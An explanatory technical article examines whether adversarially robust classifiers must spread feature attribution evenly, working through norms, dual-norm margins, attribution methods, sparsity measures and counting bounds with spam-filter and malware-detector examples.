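# Must a robust classifier spread its attribution across many input dimensions?

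## What does the claim say, and how are robustness and attribution measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes: emails into spam and legitimate mail, photographs into kinds of object, phone apps into malware and harmless software. It receives each case as a list of numbers. One number in that list, such as a pixel value, a word count or the presence of a permission, is an input dimension, or an input for short. A classifier is robust if its decision survives a specified kind of change to these numbers. The usual reason to care is that somebody may make the change on purpose. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005 fooled linear spam filters with a limited number of well-chosen edits to an email, as Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) recount in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*

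Attribution measures how much each input dimension contributed to a classifier's decision. An attribution method takes one decision and returns a vector with one number for each dimension.

The intuition behind the claim is that a robust classifier must rely a little on many inputs and not much on any one. If a decision depends on a single input, an attacker can overturn it by changing that input. If a hundred inputs each contribute a hundredth, an attacker who can change only three of them barely affects the score. A security group at the University of Cagliari, which includes Melis and colleagues, holds this view for attacks that change a few inputs (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017, *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*). Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that training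 on cases with small, damaging changes to every input instead concentrates attribution on a few inputs.

### Score, margin and budget

Take a spam filter with three inputs: the number of times that the words "free", "winner" and "meeting" occur. The filter is linear, which means that it multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, along with a constant:

f(x) = 4·x_1 + 1·x_2 − 1·x_3 − 3

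The result is the score, and the filter marks the email as spam if the score is above a threshold of 0. A spam email with one "free", four "winner" and two "meeting" is the vector x = (1, 4, 2), and its score is 4 + 4 − 2 − 3 = 3. The margin is how far the score is from the threshold on the correct side, so here it is 3. With more than two classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

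Now the spammer deletes "free" and writes "meeting" two more times. The change is the vector (−1, 0, 2). It lowers the score by 6, to −3, and the email gets through. There are four common ways to measure the size of this change.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (−1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | how many inputs change | 2 |
| l_1 | the total amount of change | 3 |
| l_2 | Euclidean length | √5, about 2.24 |
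| l_infinity | the largest single change | 2 |

(Strictly, l_0 is a count and not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

The budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, define it for any norm and note that practitioners often choose l_infinity. A budget means little without its norm, because a budget of 2 allows the spammer's edit in l_infinity but not in l_1. The l_infinity budget also allows every count to shift by 2 at once.

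The appropriate norm depends on what kind of change the attacker wants to limit. Demontis and colleagues contrast text with images. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible so that the message keeps its meaning. This is a sparse change, measured by l_0 or l_1. Someone tampering with a photograph may prefer to alter many or all pixels slightly, which blurs the picture a little instead of scattering specks over it. This is a dense change, measured by l_2 or l_infinity. For yes-or-no inputs, such as whether an app requests a given permission, every change has size 1, so l_0 and l_1 are equal. Melis and colleagues can therefore use an l_1 budget to count the features that an attacker adds to an app.

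A classifier is robust on an input if no change within the budget alters its decision. Testers can search for a counterexample by changing the input step by step in the direction that hurts the score most, or they can compute bounds on every score an attacker could reach. *TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) does both. Valid bounds can prove robustness for that input and budget, whereas a failed search cannot, because a better attacker might still succeed.

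To measure the robustness of a whole classifier, researchers usually attack many test cases and plot the detection rate against the attack budget. Melis and colleagues also summarize robustness in one number. At each budget, they average e^(−loss) over the attacked apps, where the loss is large when the classifier gets an app badly wrong, and then they average the results over budgets. For individual apps, they report the smallest number of added features that gets the app past the detector.

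### Five ways to compute attribution

The gradient is the simplest method. The attribution of input i is

∂f/∂x_i,

the rate at which the score changes when that input moves slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the value that the input has:

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The spam filter's score is linear, so its gradient is its weights, (4, 1, −1), for every email. For the email (1, 4, 2), gradient times input is (4, 4, −2). "Free" matters four times as much as "winner" under the gradient, but they matter equally under gradient times input because "winner" occurs four times in this email and "free" occurs once.

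Both answers are correct. Deleting one "free" lowers the score by 4 and deleting one "winner" lowers it by 1, so a spammer trying to delete as few occurrences as possible should start with "free". A spammer trying to remove as few distinct words as possible has no reason to prefer either, since removing every occurrence of either word takes the score from 3 to −1. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the gradient a local method because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the given case. They call gradient times input global because it describes an input's effect relative to a reference point.

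That reference point is the baseline, a case that stands for "nothing there": a black image, or an email without words. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), makes it explicit. With u for the baseline, the attribution of input i is

(x_i − u_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (u + α(x − u)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Each input's attribution is the average gradient with respect to that input along the straight line from the baseline u to the case x, multiplied by how much the input changes from u to x. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(u), a property called completeness.

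Removal of one input needs no gradient at all. Its attribution is

f(x) − f(x with x_i set to 0),

the drop in the score when that input alone disappears.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. Put the inputs in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in score at the moment it arrives; the Shapley value is the average credit over all orders. As a formula, with d inputs in all and s for the number of inputs in a set S,

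φ_i = Σ s!·(d − s − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The function v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present, and somebody has to decide what "absent" means. One choice sets the absent inputs to the baseline. Another, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) examines, averages the score over data that match the case on S. Choices of this kind can give quite different attributions when inputs are correlated.

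On the spam filter, with an empty email as baseline, every method except the plain gradient yields (4, 4, −2). These numbers add up to 6, which is the score of 3 minus the empty email's −3. Completeness is harder to achieve when the score is not linear. But Chalasani and colleagues prove that if a smooth function such as the logistic curve is applied to a linear score, integrated gradients still divides the credit in the same proportions.

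The methods disagree when inputs are redundant. Let the score be min(1, x_1 + x_2), with a threshold of one half, and let both inputs equal 1. Either input alone is enough for the decision. The gradient is (0, 0) because a small change leaves the score at 1, so gradient times input is also (0, 0). Removal gives (0, 0) because the remaining input keeps the score at 1. Integrated gradients gives (½, ½) because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The Shapley value is also (½, ½) because whichever input is added first gets all the credit. An engineer would add a spare input to protect a decision against the loss of one, yet three of the five methods assign no attribution to either input.

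Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey local additive attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs in the same order. Any statement that a classifier's attribution is even therefore needs to specify the attribution method.

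### Concentration and evenness

Attribution is concentrated when a few inputs hold most of it, and spread evenly when many inputs hold similar shares. An input's share, p_i, is the absolute value of its attribution divided by the sum of the absolute values for all inputs, so the shares add up to 1. There are several ways to measure concentration from these shares.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Entropy is −Σ p_i·ln p_i, which runs from 0, when one input has all the attribution, to ln d, when all d inputs have equal shares. Mahato and colleagues apply entropy to integrated gradients. The evenness ratio is the l_1 norm of the attribution vector divided by d times its l_infinity norm, and it runs from 1/d to 1. Demontis and colleagues use it on the weights of linear classifiers. The ratio equals 1/(d·p_max), where p_max is the largest share, so it depends only on that share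 for a given d.

The Gini index, which economists know as a measure of unequal wealth, takes in every share. Sort the shares from smallest to largest, so that p_1 is the smallest. Then

G = 1 − 2·Σ p_k · (d − k + ½)/d.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen sparsity measures against six properties and found that only the Gini index had all six. One property, "Robin Hood", requires that the measure fall when a small amount is moved from a larger entry to a smaller one. Another, "Babies", requires that it rise when entries equal to zero are added.

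Here are the values for four inputs and three ways of dividing the attribution.

| Shares | Top 1 | Top 2 | Entropy | Evenness ratio | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the vector with entries 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the sum in the Gini formula is 0.1 × (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375) + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.275, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45. The evenness ratio is 1/(4 × 0.7), or about 0.36.

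The two lower rows show that the measures can disagree about which of two vectors is more concentrated. The evenness ratio ranks the vector with 0.7 in a single place as more concentrated, while the Gini index and entropy pick the one shared between two inputs. An attacker who can wipe out one input does more damage to the first vector, and an attacker who can wipe out two does more damage to the second, so the right answer depends on how many inputs the attacker can wipe out.

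These numbers also depend on the attribution method and the number of zeros in the data. For the spam email, the Gini index is 0.33 for the gradient and 0.13 for gradient times input. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel zero attribution whatever the classifier does, and each such pixel raises the index because of the "Babies" property. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report both the index and how far it rises above that of an ordinarily trained model on the same data.

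Chalasani and colleagues and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) both say the Gini index G is 1 when a single input holds all the attribution, but the formula gives 1 − 1/d for d inputs. That is 0.75 for four inputs and 0.9987 for the 784 pixels of a standard digit image, so the error matters only in small examples. Melis and colleagues build one of their two evenness measures from the top-k shares at every k. It equals 1 − G·m/(m − 1), where m is the number of attributions counted. This reverses the Gini index and slightly rescales it, so researchers who look for evenness and those who look for concentration are using the same scale. But Melis and colleagues count only 1,000 attributions for each app, out of more than a million inputs, so their raw values are hard to compare with anyone else's.

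### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The strongest version of the claim is that every robust classifier spreads its attribution evenly across the input dimensions. This version doesn't specify a norm, a perturbation budget or an attribution method, and a single robust classifier with concentrated attribution would refute it.

A more careful version of the claim is that a classifier must rely on many inputs to withstand sparse changes, meaning large changes to a few inputs. This version does not cover dense changes. It also concerns reliance, meaning which inputs could be removed before the decision changes. The example with the spare input shows that reliance and computed attribution can differ, so the gradient could still be zero even if the claim about reliance were proved.

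Another version of the claim is that evenness predicts robustness, so that classifiers with more even attribution tend to be harder to fool. Melis and colleagues test this version on malware detectors. It would be useful in practice because computing attributions takes far less computation than simulating attacks. But the inference from evenness to robustness has exceptions. Suppose that four inputs all equal 1 and all have weight 1, and that the classifier outputs yes when their sum exceeds a threshold. Gradient times input is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is perfectly even, whatever the threshold. Setting any one input to 0 changes the decision if the threshold is 3.5, but it takes three if the threshold is 1.5. The Gini index is 0 in both cases because it depends on each input's share of the attribution, not on how far the sum is above the threshold. Whether evenness still tends to accompany robustness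 in classifiers used in practice is an empirical question, and Melis and colleagues limit their measures to sparse attacks on binary inputs.

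## Why does the answer depend on the kind of change the classifier must withstand?

For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change that flips a decision is exactly the margin divided by a norm of the weights. The norm depends on how the attacker measures the change, so the best weights are even against some attackers and concentrated against others.

### The distance to a flipped decision

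A linear classifier's score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and b is a constant. A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ, so the attacker looks for the smallest δ that lowers the score by the margin m.

With an l_infinity budget of ε, the attacker can move every input by up to ε. Moving each one by the full ε in the harmful direction lowers the score the most, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε·‖w‖_1. With an l_1 budget, each unit of change to input i lowers the score by |w_i|, so the attacker does the most harm by putting the whole budget on the input with the largest absolute weight. The score then falls by ε times that absolute weight, or ε·‖w‖_∞. With an l_2 budget, the most harmful change points directly against w and lowers the score by ε·‖w‖_2.

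The norm of the weights that appears in each case is the dual norm of the attacker's norm. So l_1 and l_infinity are dual to each other, and l_2 is dual to itself. Hölder's inequality covers all the l_p norms at once:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p · ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The decision flips when the score has fallen by m, so

smallest l_p change that flips the decision = m / ‖w‖_q.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove this in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* and write out the change that achieves the minimum for each p.

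The spam filter with weights (4, 1, −1) gave the example email a margin of 3. The formula gives distances of 3/4 = 0.75 in l_1, 3/√18 ≈ 0.71 in l_2 and 3/6 = 0.5 in l_infinity. The l_1 attacker lowers only the count of "free", by 0.75, while the l_infinity attacker shifts all three counts by half a word. A real spammer can't delete half a word, so the true distances are larger. When inputs can take only certain values, the formula gives a lower bound.

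For a single linear classifier, switching from one norm to another multiplies every case's distance to the decision boundary by the same factor, an effect *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) describes as pure compression or elongation. The choice of norm therefore doesn't affect which emails are easiest to disguise, but it can change which of two classifiers is harder to fool, because the factor depends on the weights. Risse and colleagues construct two linear classifiers, one of which is at least as robust as the other at every l_infinity budget but less robust at some l_2 budgets.

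### What a small dual norm does to the weights

A designer who wants long distances to the decision boundary must balance a large margin against a small dual norm. With two inputs, the pairs of weights whose dual norm is at most 1 form a shape in the plane. The shape is a diamond with its corners on the axes if the dual norm is l_1, a square with its corners on the diagonals if it is l_infinity, and a disc if it is l_2. The designer looks for the point in the shape that gives the largest margin.

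The margin is a linear function of the weights, so on a shape with corners it reaches its maximum at a corner. At a corner of the diamond, one weight has absolute value 1 and the other is 0, while at a corner of the square both have absolute value 1. The disc has no corners, so the maximum can lie in any direction, depending on the data. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) uses the same picture to explain why LASSO, a regression method with an l_1 penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero while an l_2 penalty doesn't.

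An attacker with an l_1 budget makes sparse changes. To withstand them, the classifier needs weights with a small l_infinity norm, so the weights should be similar in size. If the attacker has an l_infinity budget instead, the changes are dense and the classifier needs weights with a small l_1 norm, which is easiest to get by relying on only a few weights.

### One strong input and ninety-nine weak ones

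Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes, +1 and −1, using 100 inputs. Each input equals its strength in class +1 and the negative of its strength in class −1. The first input has strength 1, and the other 99 have strength 0.1. There is no noise and the threshold is 0, so the margin is the sum of each weight times its input's strength.

If all the weight is on the strong input, the margin is 1 and every norm of the weights is 1, so all three flipping distances are 1.

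If every weight is 0.01, the margin is 0.01 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 0.109. The l_1 norm of the weights is 100 × 0.01 = 1, the l_2 norm is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, and the l_infinity norm is 0.01. Dividing the margin by each of these gives 0.109, 1.09 and 10.9.

Finally, let each weight equal its input's strength, which is 1 for the strong input and 0.1 for each of the others. The margin is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. The l_2 norm of the weights is √1.99, so the l_2 distance is 1.99/√1.99 = √1.99, or about 1.41.

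| Weights | Margin | l_infinity distance | l_2 distance | l_1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the strong input | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 on every input | 0.109 | 0.109 | 1.09 | **10.9** |
| Equal to the strengths | 1.99 | 0.183 | **1.41** | 1.99 |

The bold entries are the best guarantee that any classifier, linear or not, can give for both classes. An attacker who sets every input to 0 erases the difference between the classes, so the classifier must give the same answer for both. The size of this change is the norm of the strengths, which is 1 in l_infinity, 1.41 in l_2 and 10.9 in l_1.

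In the l_infinity column, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change every weak input from 0.1 to −0.1, so that all 99 support the wrong class. The strong input only falls from 1 to 0.8. Any weight on the weak inputs then helps the attacker. An attacker with an l_1 budget of 1 can reduce the strong input to zero, but could instead reduce only ten of the weak inputs to zero, leaving 89 unchanged.

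The distances can be compared down a column but not across a row, because the norms use different units. In the row with equal weights, all three numbers measure the same change, a shift of 0.109 in every input, which has size 0.109 in l_infinity, 1.09 in l_2 and 10.9 in l_1. To convert between norms, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose multiplying the l_infinity budget by d^(1/p), where d is the number of inputs, so that the typical change per input stays the same. With 100 inputs, an l_infinity budget of 0.1 corresponds to 1 in l_2 and 10 in l_1. The classifier with equal weights narrowly withstands all three budgets. The classifier with one input has ten times the l_infinity distance it needs, but only a tenth of the l_1 distance.

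For the weights that are best in l_2, switching from the gradient to gradient times input raises the strong input's share of the attribution from 9% to 50% and the Gini index from 0.08 to 0.49.

### When all the inputs are equally strong

If all 100 inputs instead have strength 1, putting all the weight on one input still gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. A weight of 0.01 on every input gives a margin of 1 and distances of 1 in l_infinity, 10 in l_2 and 100 in l_1. Even weights now give the larger distance in l_2 as well as in l_1, because the best weights for l_2 are proportional to the signal, which here is the same on every input.

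In l_infinity the two classifiers are equally robust, as is every other classifier whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, since its margin and its l_1 norm are both 1. Robustness to dense changes therefore comes from putting weight on the inputs that are strongest relative to how far the attacker can move them, not from concentration itself. This concentrates attribution only if few inputs are strong in this sense. If one of the equal inputs instead had strength 1.01, the best l_infinity classifier would again use that input alone, but it would gain only 1% over even weights, compared with the ninefold gain in the original example.

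The units of measurement matter for the same reason. Suppose the attacker in the original example can move each weak input only a tenth as far as the strong one, perhaps because the weak inputs have a narrower range. Rescaling every input by its range then makes all the strengths equal, and the advantage of concentration disappears. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) makes the related point that the common practice of rescaling features to similar variance amounts to assuming that the disturbance is larger along some inputs than along others.

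### Training against an attacker is training with a penalty

The discussion so far has taken the weights as given, but in practice a training procedure chooses them. Xu and colleagues prove that, for one important procedure, training against an attacker is equivalent to penalizing a norm of the weights.

They use the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), where y is +1 or −1 for the correct class. The loss is zero for a case whose score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it grows in a straight line as the score gets worse. An imagined adversary may change the training cases x_i by amounts δ_i, provided that the sizes ‖δ_i‖_p add up to no more than c over the whole training set. Minimizing the worst total loss that this adversary can cause gives the same w and b as minimizing

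c·‖w‖_q + Σ max(1 − y_i·f(x_i), 0).

The first term is a regularizer, a penalty that designers had long added to keep weights small and avoid overfitting. The second is the ordinary loss on unchanged data. With p = 2, the two terms together give essentially the standard support vector machine.

Moving a case by a distance t lowers its score by at most t·‖w‖_q, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so the adversary can add at most c·‖w‖_q in total. To add exactly that much, the adversary needs one case already on the sloping part of the loss, such as a misclassified case, and can use the entire budget to move it.

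That is why the theorem assumes non-separable data, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training case right. If the data are separable, the penalized loss may overstate what the adversary can do. For separable data, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses an older result by Ben-Tal and colleagues. Among the linear classifiers that give every training case a margin of at least 1, the one with the smallest dual norm withstands the largest change, so the dual norm determines robustness here as well.

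The shared budget is a more serious restriction. Adversarial training, the usual defense for neural networks, changes each training case within a budget of its own so as to raise the loss as far as possible. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, this turns the loss on each case into

max(1 − y_i·f(x_i) + ε·‖w‖_q, 0).

The penalty is now inside the maximum, so a case with a very large margin adds nothing to the loss. The dual norm is unchanged, but the exact equivalence no longer holds. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative because such budgets allow the worst disturbance to hit many cases at once. To cover every disturbance that a shared budget of c allows across n training cases, each case needs its own budget of c, so the total disturbance can reach n·c.

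Xu and colleagues extend the theory to kernel machines, which apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, and link robustness in the transformed space to robustness in the original inputs. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to the theorem behind that link. The equivalence for linear classifiers doesn't depend on that theorem.

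Demontis and colleagues base their argument for even weights on this equivalence, whereas earlier work on spam filters had recommended them on intuition. If the attacker has an l_1 budget, the matching penalty is the l_infinity norm, and a strong penalty tends to give the weights the same small absolute value. By the same reasoning, an l_infinity attacker calls for an l_1 penalty and thus sparse weights, so the recommendation does not apply to every attacker.

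A designer can end up with one of these classifiers without choosing a penalty or training on attacks. Faghri and colleagues show that on separable data, with an exponential loss and small enough steps, the training algorithm determines the norm in which the classifier is most robust. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, approaches the linear classifier that is most robust in l_infinity. Sign gradient descent, which adjusts every weight by the same amount, approaches the one most robust in l_1. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the one most robust in l_2.

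### Why l_2 robustness cannot settle concentration

Rotating the axes doesn't change Euclidean length. If a linear classifier has weights (1, 0), rotating both the data and the weights by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71). Every score and every l_2 flipping distance stays the same, but the Gini index of the weights falls from 0.5 to 0. In 100 dimensions, a rotation can turn a single weight of 1 into a hundred weights of 0.1, again without changing any l_2 distance.

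So measuring l_2 robustness can't show whether the weights are concentrated, and requiring l_2 robustness can't by itself make them concentrated or evenly spread. Their concentration depends on how the signal lies relative to the axes. Robustness in l_1 and l_infinity does depend on the axes. The same 45-degree rotation raises the l_1 norm of the weights from 1 to 1.41, which shortens the l_infinity distances, and lowers the l_infinity norm from 1 to 0.71, which lengthens the l_1 distances.

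The same argument applies to training. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) explains that training with an l_2 penalty can be invariant to every rotation of the data, whereas an l_1 penalty preserves the invariance only for special transformations such as reordering the inputs. An l_2 penalty therefore can't favor weights that lie along an axis, because it treats all directions alike. This is a disadvantage when most inputs are irrelevant. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) cites a result that logistic regression with an l_1 penalty needs a number of training cases that grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant method with an l_2 penalty, the number needed grows at least linearly in the worst case.

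The Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves, is a practical example of such a rotation when suitably scaled, so it preserves Euclidean length. A detector for a pure tone puts weight on nearly every moment of a recording but on hardly any frequencies, and its l_2 robustness is the same under both descriptions. Faghri and colleagues find that linear convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters along the input, withstand changes whose size at each frequency is limited (an l_infinity bound). Ordinary gradient descent biases these networks toward using few frequencies. A single frequency can extend across the whole image, so whether such a classifier relies on few inputs depends on whether an input is a pixel or a frequency.

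### From linear classifiers to networks

A neural network's score isn't linear, but close to a given case it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient ∇f(x) in the role of the weights:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The flipping distance is then approximately the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. With several classes, the attacker can aim for any wrong class k, and the distance for correct class y is approximately

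min over k of [f_y(x) − f_k(x)] / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖_q.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives this formula for l_2, and *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) derives it for general l_p norms. The relevant vector is the difference between two gradients, so an attribution map for the correct class alone can miss an input that matters because it raises the score of a competing class.

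Unlike the weights of a linear classifier, the gradient of a nonlinear classifier varies from input to input. It may be concentrated on a few pixels in one photograph and spread evenly in another, so switching norms can change which photographs are easiest to attack. This is why *Adversarial Robustness Curves* warns against using linear classifiers as a general guide to robustness.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the gradient changes within the budget. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the gradient of the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The error is then at most proportional to the square of the budget, so halving the budget quarters the error bound but only halves the predicted effect. This assumption fails for ReLU networks, although the paper lists them among the networks that satisfy it. A ReLU unit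 outputs zero for a negative total and passes a positive total on unchanged, so the network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Between these switches, the scores are exactly linear. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives this as a reason to approximate the scores instead of the loss, which is curved even where the scores are linear.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) adds a penalty to the training objective for the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the perturbation budget. Without this penalty, a network can have a tiny gradient at the input and a steep one nearby, and the formula will then overestimate its robustness.

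The approximation works well for very small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, using six training methods at various strengths. They attacked the networks with iterative methods that changed pixels by up to 0.5% of their range. The attacks' success rate followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, regardless of training method. They also show that, to first order, training on an equal mix of original and attacked images adds a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient. Training against l_infinity attacks therefore penalizes the gradient's l_1 norm, as it does for a linear classifier. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, training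 selects one of the most accurate classifiers, the one that minimizes the average dual norm of the gradient plus a penalty on complexity.

### Size and shape

A penalty on the l_1 norm of the gradient can fall because the whole gradient shrinks, or because the gradient keeps the same Euclidean length but moves onto fewer inputs. Only the second changes concentration, which the Gini index and the evenness ratio measure regardless of the gradient's size.

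For a linear classifier, the effects of the gradient's shape and size can be separated exactly. Dividing the l_1 flipping distance by the l_infinity flipping distance cancels the margin and leaves ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_∞, which is the number of inputs times the evenness ratio. In the example with one strong input, this quotient is 1 when all the weight is on that input and 100 when the weights are equal. Shape therefore determines how robustness in one norm compares with robustness in another. Shape alone does not determine the level of robustness, which also depends on how close the threshold is. The gradient's size matters only relative to the margin, because multiplying the weights and the constant by ten makes both the gradient and the margin ten times larger and leaves every distance unchanged.

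In the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the improvement came mostly from a smaller gradient. Its average l_1 and l_2 norms fell together along nearly a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. The ratio of these norms measures the gradient's shape, ranging from 1 when the gradient is concentrated on a single input to √d when it is spread evenly over all d inputs, and this ratio hardly changed. If the margin stays the same, a smaller gradient of the same shape increases every flipping distance by the same factor, which explains why networks trained against attacks in one norm also resisted attacks in another.

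Lunk and colleagues found that training image networks against l_infinity attacks changed the shape of their gradients. They used two measures of sparsity, and both rose with the training budget. The first, the fraction of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, mixes size with shape, because shrinking the whole gradient pushes more entries under the threshold. The second, Hoyer sparsity, uses the ratio of the l_1 norm to the l_2 norm and doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so its rise shows that the gradients became more concentrated. Training against l_2 attacks didn't raise Hoyer sparsity, which fits the rotation argument.

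The two sets of experiments may be compatible. Lunk and colleagues tested robustness to perturbations of about 3% of the pixel range, six times as large as those Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used. Also, a straight line fitted to averages can hide changes in the gradients of individual images.

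## How widely must reliance be spread to withstand changes to a few inputs?

Dual norms favor weights of similar size against an attacker who changes a few inputs a lot, but they don't give the number of inputs a classifier needs. For yes-or-no inputs, a short counting argument gives that number, and it still allows one input to dominate.

### At least 2k + 1 inputs

Write each input as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let the score be w·x with no constant term, and let the threshold be 0. The contribution of input i is c_i = w_i·x_i, which is also its gradient times input. Suppose that the contributions add up to a positive total T, so the decision is yes. (A no decision works the same way with the signs reversed.)

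Flipping input i turns its contribution into −c_i and so lowers the score by 2c_i. If an attacker flips every input in a set S, the new score is

T − 2·Σ c_i, where the sum runs over S.

An attacker who can flip k inputs does the most damage by flipping the k with the largest contributions. The decision therefore survives any k flips exactly when the k largest contributions add up to less than T/2.

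Suppose that at most 2k inputs have positive contributions. The k largest make up at least half of the positive sum, because at most k others remain, none larger. The positive sum is at least T, since negative contributions can only reduce the total. So the k largest add up to at least T/2, and the attacker wins. To survive any k flips, a decision needs at least 2k + 1 inputs with positive contributions. A majority vote among 2k + 1 equal inputs meets this minimum when all of them agree. With 21 inputs, any ten contribute 10/21 of the total, or 48%, which is less than the half the attacker needs.

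A large constant term can make a single decision robust however few inputs the classifier depends on. With ten inputs of weight 1 and a constant of 100, for example, the answer is always yes. But if a classifier must give both yes and no answers that withstand k changes, it still has to depend on at least 2k + 1 inputs, even if it is nonlinear. Suppose it depends on at most 2k inputs, and take one case that it accepts and one that it rejects. The two cases differ in at most 2k of the inputs that matter. Changing half of these in one case to match the other produces a middle case within k relevant changes of both. The classifier must either accept or reject this middle case, so one of the two original decisions doesn't survive k changes. The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a receiver can always correct k errors only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2k + 1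 places.

If an attacker can only erase inputs, setting them to 0, each erasure lowers the score by c_i instead of 2c_i. Then k + 1 equal inputs are enough to withstand k erasures.

### One input can hold 40%

The criterion limits the k largest contributions together and says little about any one of them. Let one input hold 40% of the total, and let m other inputs share the remaining 60% equally. An attacker with ten flips takes the big input and nine small ones, so the decision survives if

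0.4 + 9 × 0.6/m < 0.5,

which holds when m is greater than 54. With 55 small inputs, each holds about 1.1%, and the attacker's ten hold 49.8%. The big input counts for almost 37 times as much as any other, yet no choice of ten flips changes the decision.

The same calculation for other shares shows how much finer the rest has to be as the big input grows.

| Share of the largest input | Equal small inputs needed to survive any 10 flips |
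|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 40% | 55 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 460 |

At 50% no number is enough, because flipping the big input alone brings the score down to the threshold or below it.

A more even classifier can therefore be less robust. The classifier with 56 inputs has a Gini index of 0.38. One with 20 equal inputs has a Gini index of 0 but survives only nine flips, since ten bring it to a tie. For a fixed number of inputs, an even division is still the safest, so a classifier with 56 equal inputs would survive 27 flips. Giving one input 40% of the total reduces the number of flips a classifier can survive, but a designer can make up for this by adding inputs.

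If all contributions are positive, a classifier that survives ten flips must have a second-largest share below a quarter and a tenth-largest share below 5%. This limits concentration, but much less than requiring the classifier to rely "not much on any one" input.

### Sufficient sets and the changes that overturn them

The count relies on contributions that add up, which nonlinear classifiers don't generally have. A description borrowed from logic applies to every classifier. For a given case, a set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. A set is overturning if an attacker can change the decision by changing only inputs in that set.

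A set of inputs is overturning exactly when it shares at least one input with every sufficient set. If it shares no input with some sufficient set, an attacker who changes only the inputs in it leaves that sufficient set untouched, so the decision stands. If it overlaps every sufficient set, the inputs outside it can't be sufficient, since they don't overlap it, so some change inside it alters the decision.

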